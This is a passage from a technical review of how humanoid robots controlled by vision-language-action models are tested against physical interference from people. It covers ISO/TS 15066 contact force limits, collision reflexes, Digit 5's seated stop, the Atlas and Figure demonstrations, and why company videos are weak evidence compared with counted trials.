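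None of these benchmarks uses a humanoid, which would have to keep its balance while it waits and could also hit someone with an elbow or knee. The closest evidence is in *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA*, where Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026) moved the target object slightly while a real G1 was working. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 4 of 10 trials on its own and in 8 of 10 when software tracked the object and checked each step.

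The benchmarks also differ in what contact they allow. HARP-Bench must let the robot touch objects in the avatar's hand because the robot sometimes has to take them. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work around people, counts contact with anything a person is holding as a safety failure. A rule in LIBERO-Safety can instead limit how hard the gripper presses on a hand, which at least separates a light touch from a squeeze.

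HARP-Bench tests whether a robot avoids contact with people. It uses the avatar's body only to measure distance, so the body offers the robot no physical resistance. If a person grabbed the robot's wrist, the run would count as a failure from the first touch, whether the robot then relaxed its arm or wrenched it free.

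## Contact limits and the choice to resist, yield or stop

Safety engineers allow some contact, but they limit how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. A brush against someone's forearm can be acceptable even if a squeeze is not.

### How hard a robot may press

The usual contact limits come from the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues trace them to research on when people begin to feel pain, which happens well before injury.

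The specification sets separate limits for brief impacts and for clamps, in which the robot traps part of the body against something for more than half a second. The force limit for an impact is twice the limit for a clamp, except on the head, where the specification permits no impacts. These are some of its values:

| Body part | Clamp force | Impact force | Clamp pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None permitted | 110 N/cm² |
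| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

A robot has to meet both the force and the pressure limit. Pressing on the breastbone with 140 newtons is just within the force limit, but if that force acts on a single square centimeter, it exceeds the pressure limit of 120 newtons per square centimeter. Humanoids are strong enough to exceed these limits. Thor pulled a rope with 168 newtons, which would be too much if the robot pinned someone's hand to a table with that force.

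For impacts, the limits translate into a maximum speed. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the collision, $m_R$ is the moving mass of the robot's arm and $m_H$ is the mass of the body part. ISO/TS 15066 models a hand as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kg can therefore hit a free hand at 1.4 meters per second before it reaches 280 newtons. If the hand is flat on a table and cannot recoil, the whole 5 kg counts, and the maximum speed drops to 0.46 meters per second.

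Engineers measure these forces with a device that stands in for the human body. To represent a hand, Vorndamme and colleagues used a device with a rubber cover over a spring as stiff as a hand. It records the force for one second after first contact. The early peak counts as the impact force and the later force as the clamping force. One second is too short for a grab, so a test that includes grabs would have to record until the person lets go.

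In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and moved the contact limits into the part that covers complete installations. This makes sense because the same arm may be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a knife. Vorndamme and colleagues note that the limits mainly concern blunt surfaces larger than one square centimeter, so they offer little guidance on sharp tools. ISO 10218 also doesn't apply to robots in homes.

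### The first 25 milliseconds

Limits on force are only useful if the robot can detect contact and react to it. Much of the evidence on reactions goes back to 2008, when Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, ran a 14 kg arm from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) into a crash dummy, a test rig and a person. Their detection method built on a scheme that some of them had published two years earlier. The robot computes the torque each joint should need for its planned movement and subtracts it from the torque the joint's sensor measures:

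$$\tau_{\text{external}} \approx \tau_{\text{measured}} - \tau_{\text{expected}}$$

If the difference in any joint exceeds a threshold, at first 10% of the joint's maximum torque, the robot treats it as a collision.

The researchers compared five reactions on the test rig, a sprung sled that roughly imitated a human arm, at 0.4 meters per second:

| Reaction | What the arm does | What happened on the rig |
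|---|---|---|
| None | Continues along its path | Kept pushing against the spring |
| Stop | Holds the position it had at detection | Lost contact quickly, then the sled bounced back into it |
| Float | Cancels its own weight and otherwise moves freely | Force fell to zero within 0.4 seconds |
| Float with less inertia | As above, but behaves like a lighter arm | Almost the same as floating |
| Retreat | Moves away from the force | Fastest to withdraw, but some force lingered after the sled bounced back |

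None of the reactions reduced the first peak, which had passed within 25 milliseconds. Impacts between a hard robot and a head are over even sooner, in 4 to 10 milliseconds. The only protection against that peak is to have the robot move slowly before contact, or to build it light and soft.

Reactions helped much more with the softer chest. When the arm hit a person's chest at 0.7 meters per second, it detected the contact after about 14 milliseconds. Stopping and floating both kept the force below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero within a tenth of a second. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons, the single limit in ISO 10218 at the time. Haddadin and colleagues considered that limit too strict for blunt impacts, because it takes about 1,780 newtons to create a 50% risk of breaking an elbow. The later limits for each body part still stayed close to 150 newtons,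 because they are meant to prevent pain as well as fractures.

A robot's reaction can help during the contact that follows the first impact, and a grab consists almost entirely of this phase. Vorndamme and colleagues add that most real injuries from robots, and especially deaths, come from the sustained force after the first impact. The robot's response to a grab therefore matters more for safety than its response to a bump.

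Detecting a grab is a different problem from detecting a collision. Haddadin and colleagues halved their detection threshold by filtering out slow changes in torque, which mostly come from errors in the robot's model of itself. But a person who takes hold of an arm and gradually pulls harder also produces a slow change. The researchers could still estimate slow forces in parallel, but with the less sensitive method. Detection is harder still when a humanoid is carrying a box. Vorndamme and colleagues report that the forces of handling an object are hard to distinguish from those of a collision using joint sensors alone.

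The 2008 study also included a gentler response for people who touch the robot on purpose. A light push against the direction of travel slows the arm along its planned path, a firmer push stops it, and an even firmer one sends it back along the path. On Justin, DLR's two-armed humanoid, pushing one elbow slowed both arms, the hands, the torso and the neck together. If the force exceeded a set level, the arm switched to one of the collision reactions.

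That rule treats gentle contact as intentional and hard contact as accidental. This is reasonable for a cooperative colleague but fails in the cases that matter here. Someone trying to topple the robot and someone trying to pull its arm away from a child will both use a lot of force on purpose, and the robot cannot tell them apart by force alone.

### When switching off makes things worse

According to Vorndamme and colleagues, the standards specify only one reaction to a collision, a fast safety stop. This works well for an arm bolted to a table, which can brake its joints, cut power and stay where it is, but a two-legged robot that cuts power in mid-stride falls over.

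The fall could easily be worse than the contact that caused the stop. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) lists the weight of Agility Robotics' latest humanoid as 284 pounds (about 129 kg), which is a force of about 1,260 newtons. If just a ninth of that weight rested on someone's chest, it would reach the clamp limit, even without the impact of the fall.

Agility used a Category 1 stop on the previous Digit. In this type of stop, the motors keep their power while the machine slows and lose it only once it has stopped, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. On Digit, the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

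This solves the problem when nobody is touching the robot. Digit may have to take another step or two to stop safely, and a person pulling its arm can prevent it from placing its feet where it needs them. The steps may also take it toward that person. A test should therefore trigger the stop while a person or machine is holding the robot, as well as while it walks freely.

Agility also proposed a separate ISO standard for "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators", a term that includes humanoids. ISO's standard on the subject, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and was still a working draft in 2025. Testers can already use the contact limits for robot arms to judge a humanoid's grip or elbow, but those limits do not specify how the robot should shut down while someone is leaning on it.

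### A robot that sits down

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) introduced a more cautious design in September. Digit 5 is supposed to work without the barriers that earlier Digits had to work behind. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls this a milestone but adds that humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

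*New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Agility's release, which says that Digit 5 uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Agility's chief technology officer said that the choice depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. The robot also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves and has an independent safety controller.

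Sitting down before shutting down gives a humanoid robot less far to fall. Once it rests stably on the ground, it can presumably cut power like a fixed arm. An interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes a similar goal, in which the robot has to recognize a person and then power off parts of itself.

A robot may not have enough time to sit down before a person reaches it. Safety standards for machinery commonly assume that people approach at 1.6 meters per second. If a robot needed two seconds to detect someone and sit down, it would have to start when the person was still 3.2 meters away, which a blind corner may not allow. At the same speed, a person would cross HARP-Bench's 10-centimeter safety threshold in about 0.06 seconds. Digit 5 can also stand still, which is faster but leaves it upright and easy to push over.

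A robot can sit down when someone comes closer, but sitting may be the wrong response once that person has taken hold of it. If the robot lowers itself while someone grips its wrist, it pulls the person down with it. Its folding legs can also trap a hand or foot between thigh and shin. Vorndamme and colleagues list clamping within the robot's own structure as one of their five types of collision, and consider it about as dangerous as being pinned against a wall.

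The public accounts of Digit 5 describe how it responds to people it detects nearby, so they are evidence about avoiding contact, not about handling it. The design also lets anyone stop the robot by walking up to it. That drawback is acceptable in a warehouse with trained staff, but in a shopping mall the robot might spend much of the day kneeling.

### Five responses to a grab

When someone grabs the robot, it can hold its position, give way, pause, let go of the object it is holding, or stop altogether. Vorndamme and colleagues provide a way to compare these options by sorting reflexes according to what happens to the task. They define a reflex as a prepared reaction that temporarily takes over from normal control after an unforeseen collision.

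A task-preserving reflex keeps the planned path and changes only the timing. If the plan puts the hand at $x(t)$ at time $t$, the reflex moves it to

$$x^*(t) = x\big(f(t)\big)$$

where $f$ can slow down but never runs backward. A task-relaxing reflex follows the plan in some directions and gives way in others. For example, a robot wiping a table could let a person push its hand sideways while it kept the same pressure on the surface. Everything else is task-abandoning, including braking, floating and retreating.

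| Response | How it fits the taxonomy | Main danger for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Braking, with the motors on | Keeps a trapped hand trapped and passes the pull on to the feet |
| Give way | Task-relaxing if part of the plan continues, otherwise task-abandoning | Spills what it carries or swings into something else |
| Pause | Task-preserving | Resumes while the person is still in the way |
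| Let go of the object | Not among the reflexes they tested | Drops something hot, heavy or fragile |
| Stop and wait for a person | Braking | Falls if it loses power while standing |

A paused robot continues by itself, but a stopped one waits for permission. The two can look identical from outside, so a test that ends as soon as the robot stands still cannot show whether it has paused or stopped.

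Vorndamme and colleagues tested ten reflexes on a Franka arm fixed to a table. In one experiment, the arm came down on an artificial hand at 0.23 meters per second. In another, a 19-centimeter lever attached to the arm struck an obstacle, twisting the arm's wrist. In the third, the arm hit an obstacle above it, and the artificial hand was placed below to record what would happen to a person there if the arm pulled back too quickly.

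Stopping and floating did best overall, though stopping can leave a hand clamped. The reflex that moved away at a speed proportional to the force did badly, exceeding the speed limit by so much that the arm triggered its own error stop. A robot that jumps back from every touch can hurt a second person, or hit the first one again from another side.

The most useful reflex for a humanoid carrying a cup was a hybrid that lets the hand float to a new position but holds its angle. With ordinary floating at reduced inertia, the hand tilted more than the 10 degrees the researchers allowed for an open container, while the hybrid kept it nearly level. The hybrid suits the forearm pull described at the start because the person can move the arm without spilling the water. This would be harder on a humanoid, because its torso also tilts when someone pulls.

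The researchers based several of their limits, including the 10-degree one, on experience because the injury data needed to derive them does not exist yet. They also assumed one robot, one person and at most one unexpected contact at a time, which excludes a person who grabs the arm with one hand and the cup with the other.

The method chooses a reflex based on the robot's task, what it holds, the type of collision, dangerous objects nearby and the state of the person, including whether the person meant to touch it. Vorndamme and colleagues also assume that this intention is known, either because the workplace allows only one possibility or because the robot can work it out. This assumption is much harder to meet. A factory cell with trained staff may allow only one possibility, but for a humanoid in a kitchen, most of the problem is working out why someone has grabbed it.

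### When the person is right

After a reflex, Vorndamme and colleagues' system waits for a signal, such as a touch or a timeout, then returns to where the collision happened and continues the task. This is sensible if the contact was an accident, but if the person grabbed the arm because the robot was about to do something wrong, the robot will go back and do it.

Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) argues against treating pushes as disturbances. People often push a robot because its goal is not quite right, so the push is information about what the goal should be. Suppose a robot is about to spill a drink and someone grabs its hand. If the robot behaves like a spring, it gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go and spills the drink.

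In the method it describes, the robot scores possible movements by features such as the angle of the cup or the distance from the table, each with a weight $\theta$. When a person pushes, the robot bends its planned path $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted, $\xi_H$. It then changes the weights in proportion to the difference in features between the two paths:

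$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the robot reacts. If someone levels a tilting cup, the robot gives more weight to keeping it upright and replans the rest of the movement.

Ten people tried this on a real robot that began each of three tasks with the wrong goal. They had to teach it to keep a cup upright, to move closer to a table, and to go around a laptop instead of over it. The learning robot did the tasks better than one that only behaved like a spring, and people spent less time and effort correcting it.

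The study shows that a robot can learn from a push when the person is trying to help and the relevant feature is already on the robot's list of features. Every participant was correcting a real mistake. A robot that learned from every push would also learn from a teenager who kept shoving its arm toward the edge of the table. The robot in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* has the same weakness because it gave way to contacts it classified as intentional, which could include the teenager's shoves.

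There is a serious case for letting a robot finish its task when someone grabs it. A delivery robot that any passerby can stop is of little use, and some people will stop it for fun. Stopping can also cause harm, for instance if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil or one end of a heavy cabinet. In those cases, it may be safest for the robot to keep a firm grip, put the object down and only then yield.

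The case against is stronger for the robots of today. VLAs still make many mistakes, especially with people around, so someone who grabs one has often seen a real problem. The possible costs are also very unequal. Suppose that pausing for no good reason costs $D$, that ignoring a genuine warning costs $H$, and that a share $p$ of grabs are warnings. Pausing is better on average when

$$p > \frac{D}{D + H}$$

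If ignoring a warning is a thousand times as bad as pausing needlessly, the robot should pause when grabbed, even if only one grab in a thousand is a warning. Pranks would have to be extremely common to justify ignoring a grab.

This argument supports pausing, but not obeying the person. Grabbing a tray of medicine from a hospital robot does not give a stranger the right to take it. A pause gives the robot's slow upper control layer time to assess the scene and the person time to speak.

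### What a trial has to record

A contact test needs to record the force over time, measured on the person's side by a sensor or an instrumented dummy, along with the body part and the size of the contact area. The peak force alone is not enough, because 200 newtons on a hand is within the limit for an impact but above the limit for a clamp. The result therefore depends on whether the force drops below 140 newtons within half a second.

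That half-second is also a natural deadline for the robot's response. Testers should record when the contact began, when the robot's behavior first changed, and when the force fell below the clamp limit. A robot that detects a grab in 14 milliseconds but takes two seconds to loosen its arm still misses the deadline.

Test records should list falls separately, including the direction of each fall and whether the robot would have landed within reach of the person. They should also list separately any steps the robot takes to keep its balance, since it could step on someone's foot. A trial counts as a fall if a tether catches the robot.

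Whether the response suited the person's purpose is harder to measure, because testers can easily talk themselves into approving whatever the robot did. They can avoid this by assigning a purpose to each trial and writing down the acceptable responses in advance:

| Purpose of the grab | Example | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| To obstruct | A person holds the forearm to annoy the robot | Yield or pause, stay upright, and resume after release |
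| To correct | A person levels a cup that the robot is tilting | Keep the cup level for the rest of the task |
| To prevent harm | A person pulls the arm back from a child with hot water in reach | Stop, keep the water under control, and wait for permission to continue |

The pull on the arm should be the same in all three cases, so that the robot can tell the purpose of the pull only from the scene and anything the person says. A robot that always pauses and then resumes would pass the first case and fail the other two. In the third, the robot fails if it carries the water to its destination, even if it never exceeds a contact limit.

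## Live trials and company demonstrations on real humanoids

A search up to early December 2026 found no published trial in which people deliberately bumped, shoved or grabbed a humanoid while a VLA was controlling it during a task. The evidence from real hardware is limited to a small trial with a fixed arm, company videos, and several tests in which nobody interferes with the robot.

### People in the way of a real arm

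In the xArm experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, a person blocked the arm or took away the mug or towel it was hanging up. They trained a π0.5 policy for each task on 100 demonstrations and ran each method in ten tabletop setups under three conditions, so every disturbed trial has an undisturbed counterpart. The table combines the two tasks, so each cell covers 20 trials.

| | Undisturbed | Person blocks the arm | Person moves the object |
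|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| π0.5 with an agent that looks between calls | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| π0.5 with an agent and a running monitor | 13 | 13 | 12 |

In the middle row, a general AI model decided how long to run π0.5 and regained control only when that time was up. It had the same cameras and tools for moving the arm as the version with the monitor, yet it never succeeded when a person blocked the arm. The monitor's advantage came from watching during the movement, and a more capable agent would probably not have made up for its absence. In the simulated kitchen, switching to the more expensive GPT-6 Astra left success unchanged at 38%.

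The agent took 4.3 seconds on average to make a decision, and the arm stayed still during that time. A humanoid would have to keep its balance throughout the delay, possibly while someone held on to its wrist.

The trial provides no data on how the robot handles contact, because any touch counted as a failure. Chen and colleagues also regard large real-world tests with human subjects as infeasible, since unexpected robot behavior could hurt the subjects. The risk is greater with a humanoid, which can fall on people as well as hit them, and this may be the main reason nobody has published such a trial. A laboratory could reduce the risk by using a padded machine to shove a tethered robot during a task, with no person within reach.

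Tests of human presence can overstate a robot's robustness if people don't interfere with its work. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), people moved freely around a rigid arm and a soft one while a vision-language-action (VLA) model controlled the arms. Their movement did not affect performance as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace, and the paper takes this as confirmation of strong robustness to human presence. But that condition excludes the interference a robot would face from people who block or interrupt its work.

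### Atlas and the closed lid

The best-known example on a humanoid is a video that Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute released in August 2025. In it, Boston Dynamics' Atlas sorts and packs parts of the company's four-legged robot while a person closes the lid of the box Atlas is using and slides the box across the floor. Atlas adjusts each time and continues working.

The companies call the model a large behavior model, but it is effectively a VLA because it takes camera images, joint readings and a written instruction and produces movements for the whole body. It has 450 million parameters and learned from demonstrations by operators who steered the robot in virtual reality. It predicts 48 actions at a time, at 30 per second, and usually carries out 24 of them before it uses a new image. The last of those 24 is based on an image about 0.77 seconds old, plus the computing time.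 If someone closes the lid just after an image is taken, Atlas may keep reaching for the opening for most of a second. This hardly matters with a cardboard lid unless the person's hand is still in the box.

The developers disclosed that early versions of the model could not cope when a part fell on the floor or a lid closed, so they recorded demonstrations of the robot recovering from such events and retrained the model on them. This fits the experiments of Liufu and colleagues on two real arms, where recovery demonstrations greatly increased success under interference. Because Atlas had been trained on the kind of disturbance shown in the video, the video is weak evidence about other kinds, such as a person holding the lid shut.

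The companies did not report how many attempts they made, how many times Atlas failed after an interference, or its success rate on the same work without interference. The person never touches the robot, so the video shows what HARP-Bench calls an interruption, not a bump, shove or grab.

### Kicks without a task

Kicking demonstrations test whether a robot can recover from a blow. Unitree, for example, has released footage in which people kick a G1, and the robot catches itself or gets back up. Such a video shows that the whole-body controller can handle at least one kick of that strength, from that direction, at that point in the robot's step. Because the robot has no task to resume, it can step anywhere and end up facing any direction.

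The strength of the kick is also unknown. A viewer could estimate it from how fast the robot's body moves off. A 35 kg robot that suddenly gains half a meter per second has received about 17 N·s, well below the hardest hits on Digit. But this is a lower bound, because the feet push back against the floor during the kick, and a camera does not record that force.

A 2016 Boston Dynamics video of an earlier Atlas shows both interference with the object and a shove, which the 2025 video does not. As Atlas lifted a box, a man with a hockey stick knocked it from the robot's hands and slid it out of reach. He then pushed the robot over from behind, and it got up. Atlas ran hand-engineered software at the time, and printed markers on the box made it easy to locate, so the video provides little evidence about VLAs.

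Athletic demonstrations leave the same gap. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung points out that a sprinting robot follows a set route on a track that does not change. He proposes judging robots meant to live with people by whether they detect their own mistakes and recover without help, and by how long they work before someone has to step in. Both measures would be useful in an interference test, although a robot's own mistakes usually disturb it less than a determined person can.

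### How well humanoids work when nobody interferes

Measuring the effect of interference requires knowing how often the robot succeeds when left alone, and for humanoids that rate is still modest. Figure published the most thorough results on real robots in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot was the Figure 03 running Helix 2.5, the successor to the Helix 02 system described earlier.

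Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, describes the rules of Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes. Figure had trained the model on each chore elsewhere, but it collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training for the chores. The robot got no partial credit. For the toys, it had to put all 13 to 15 in a basket, with one minute per toy. For the towels, it had to fold four and put them in a basket, with three minutes per towel. For the bed, it had to move two pillows and both corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat, with one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

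Figure also compared two versions of the model. One learned only from robot data for each chore, and the other first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of human behavior. The rest of the training and the tests were the same.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
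| All | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The strict scoring understates how well the robot performs single steps. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate for the whole room would mean about 94% per toy. A person who interferes adds another step that can go wrong, probably a much harder one.

With 420 trials, the margin of error on the 56% is about five points either way. The true margin should be somewhat wider, because the robot tried each chore only four or five times in each home, and attempts in the same cramped bedroom tend to succeed or fail together.

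Figure stopped a trial and counted it as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. That rule is sensible, but it counts a robot that left one toy under the sofa the same as one that was about to hit someone. The success rate therefore doesn't show how safe the robot was, even when nobody interfered with it.

Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), released four hours of footage from the homes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes some of it. Staff threw objects around the room and handed the robot a basket. When the robot failed to grasp the last object, it tried again from another angle. It was recovering from its own error rather than from a push, and the people in the room were helping it.

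Figure's trial counts are much better evidence than its video, because even four hours of footage can show only some of the trials. Folding four towels took the robot more than five minutes. If that pace is typical, the 87 successful towel trials alone would fill over seven hours.

Humanoids have also worked for long periods in factories, but mostly away from people. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the earlier Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours. BMW's account of the pilot also mentions additional safety barriers and partitions. The pilot provides a lot of evidence about the robot's endurance but presumably very little about how it responds to physical interference, since the barriers were there to keep people out of reach.

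General AI models can now control a humanoid directly in simulation. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had such models control a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task in five scenes, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice.

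| Model | Full successes | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 100 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 of 100 | 53.7 |

Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart, which accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. In every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack, and no model had any laundry in the washing machine at the end. The scenes changed between practice and test, which is a fair check of whether skills carry over, but nobody pushed the robot or took anything from it.

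The same model does worse on real arms. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials on average, more than double the 19.6% GPT-6 Astra achieved two months earlier. Six identical workstations can run all 480 trials in a day, and people label every failed grasp and collision. At that rate, running enough real trials for interference tests would not take too long, at least for arms that do not have to be picked up off the floor.

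These numbers go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. A video from 2025 may therefore show far less than the same company's robot can do now. But a robot that improves when undisturbed may not improve as much when people interfere with it. Chen and colleagues' strongest simulated policy also lost the most percentage points when a person was present.

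### Why a video is not a test

A company that makes a video can choose which tasks and encounters to show. Someone who had seen Artificial Analysis' results could film GPT-6.2 Astra playing the piano perfectly in scene after scene, and the footage would be genuine but would tell viewers nothing about how it handles laundry. The video of Digit 5 that Tangermann describes shows the robot kneeling when one person comes around a corner. It doesn't show two people arriving from different sides, or a person who keeps walking.

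The company also chooses the disturbance and can rehearse it. The person in the Atlas video interferes in ways that the developers had already included in the training data. A warehouse robot should practice the disturbances its makers expect, but a test must also include some that the developers did not know about, because otherwise it measures only how well the robot handles rehearsed cases.

Unreported failures are a bigger problem. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of filming at least one success in $n$ attempts is

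$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A robot that recovers from interference only one time in ten has about a 90% chance of recovering at least once in 22 attempts, which is enough for a usable video. In Chen and colleagues' tests, π0.5 without the monitor succeeded in 1 of 40 disturbed trials, when a person moved the towel and put it back. A video of that trial alone would have made π0.5 look robust.

Nothing suggests that Boston Dynamics filmed its robot this way, and its engineers may well have needed only a few takes, but nobody outside the companies can tell. Remote control is another reason for doubt in some cases. Salvador notes that buyers of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, will be able to schedule a remote expert for difficult chores. If an operator takes over after a push, the recovery is the operator's achievement, so companies have to disclose who was in control throughout a video.

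Finally, a video rarely includes a comparison run without the disturbance. If a person shoves a Figure robot while it tidies toys and the robot fails, that failure means little by itself, because the robot fails at this chore 60% of the time anyway. In Chen and colleagues' trial, the monitored arm hung up the mug in 6 of 10 setups when a person blocked it and in 6 of 10 when undisturbed, so blocking the arm did not reduce its success rate.

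| | Does the robot have a task? | Does a person interfere? | Are failures counted? | Is there an undisturbed comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas video, 2025 | Yes | Yes, with objects | No | No |
| Kicking videos | No | Yes, with the body | No | No |
| Figure's home trials | Yes | No | Yes | All trials are undisturbed |
| Artificial Analysis | Yes, simulated | No | Yes | All trials are undisturbed |
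| Chen and colleagues, real arm | Yes | Yes, with the path and objects | Yes | Yes |

Figure is closer to running a real interference test than the table suggests. It already has a humanoid, a set of chores, strict scoring and a way to compare two conditions with 140 trials each. If it compared leaving the robot alone with pulling it once by the forearm, instead of comparing two kinds of training, that many trials would usually be enough to detect a drop of about 17 points. Parsuram and colleagues' stiff controller dropped 40 points under the hardest pull, and a drop that large would be obvious.

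### What one success can prove

A single honest demonstration is enough to show that a robot can do something at all, however many other robots fail at it. The Atlas video showed that one learned model could make a two-legged robot step, crouch, reach and recover after a box was moved. Before that, most evidence of recovery came from arms bolted to a table, and it was reasonable to suspect that balancing would make recovery harder.

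A demonstration can also help testers decide what to test. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was remarkably good. The same model scored only 19.6% on XDOF's two-armed tasks, so the painting was a poor guide to its reliability. But the painting did show that the model was well worth testing, which had not been obvious for a general model with no special training for robots.

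In XDOF's results, models failed all 143 valid attempts to spread out a T-shirt before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. That first success mattered because a benchmark can't separate good systems from bad ones using a behavior that never occurs. The first robot that keeps working while someone holds its arm will be interesting for the same reason, even if it succeeds only once in twenty tries.

Videos are also cheap to make, and their makers can try disturbances that no benchmark includes. Closing a lid on a robot, for example, is a good test that takes a person two seconds. Programming the same event into a simulator, with a lid that flexes and a hand that might get caught, would take much longer.

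A filmed failure is much stronger evidence about safety than a filmed success. The case of a humanoid kicking a child at a public demonstration proved that the hazard was real, whereas one calm encounter is almost no evidence that a robot is safe. If a robot makes no harmful contact in $n$ independent trials, its true rate of harmful contact could still be as high as roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. It would take about 300 clean trials to put that rate below 1%, and the result would cover only the kinds of interference tested.

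## What the tests share and how to combine them

Every existing test covers part of what an interference test needs. The table compares the main ones.

| Test | Target of the disturbance | Source of the disturbance | Does a VLA act? | Must the robot balance? | Setting | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThorArena, Yu and colleagues | Both hands | Forces recorded from people | No | Yes | Simulation | A fall or poor tracking lowers one score |
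| RobustVLA, Guo and colleagues | The arm, and separately images, instructions and movements | The simulator | Yes | No | Simulation, plus hardware without pushes | Unfinished task |
| RoboRecover, Li and colleagues | The arm's position and the scene | Earlier mistakes, noise or a person with a 3D mouse | Yes | No | Simulation | Unfinished task |
| HARP-Bench, Zhou and colleagues | Objects and the space around them | An avatar, or a person on hardware | In simulation only | No | Simulation and a real arm | Unfinished task, or any touch in simulation |
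| Push test, RoboCup Humanoid League | The body | A swinging bottle | No | Yes | Hardware | No return to stable walking |
| EUROBENCH pendulum | The chest | A motor-driven pendulum | No | Yes, on wheels | Hardware | A fall |
| Linear impactor, Weng and colleagues | The torso | A ram | No | Yes | Hardware | A fall |
| G1 pulling experiment, Parsuram and colleagues | One hand | A simulated pull | Yes | Yes | Probably simulation | Box not lifted |
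| Real xArm, Chen and colleagues | The arm's path and objects | A person | Yes | No | Hardware | Unfinished task or any touch |

Only the G1 pulling experiment combines a VLA with a robot that has to balance, and it includes no person the robot could hurt. None of the tests measures the force on a person while a VLA is running.

### Two opposite rules about contact

ThorArena and HARP-Bench treat contact in opposite ways. If a person held a robot's wrist while it worked, ThorArena would score how well the robot kept its pose, but HARP-Bench would fail the run at the first touch. A robot that backed away from every hand could have a perfect safety record in HARP-Bench, but the test wouldn't show how it behaves when someone grabs it.

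The two rules suit different moments, so averaging the scores would not help. Before contact, a robot should keep clear of people, so HARP-Bench's rule makes sense. Once a person has chosen to grab the robot, the touch is no longer a fault, and a test should instead score how hard the robot presses and how it responds. A test can apply both rules if it records who started the contact.

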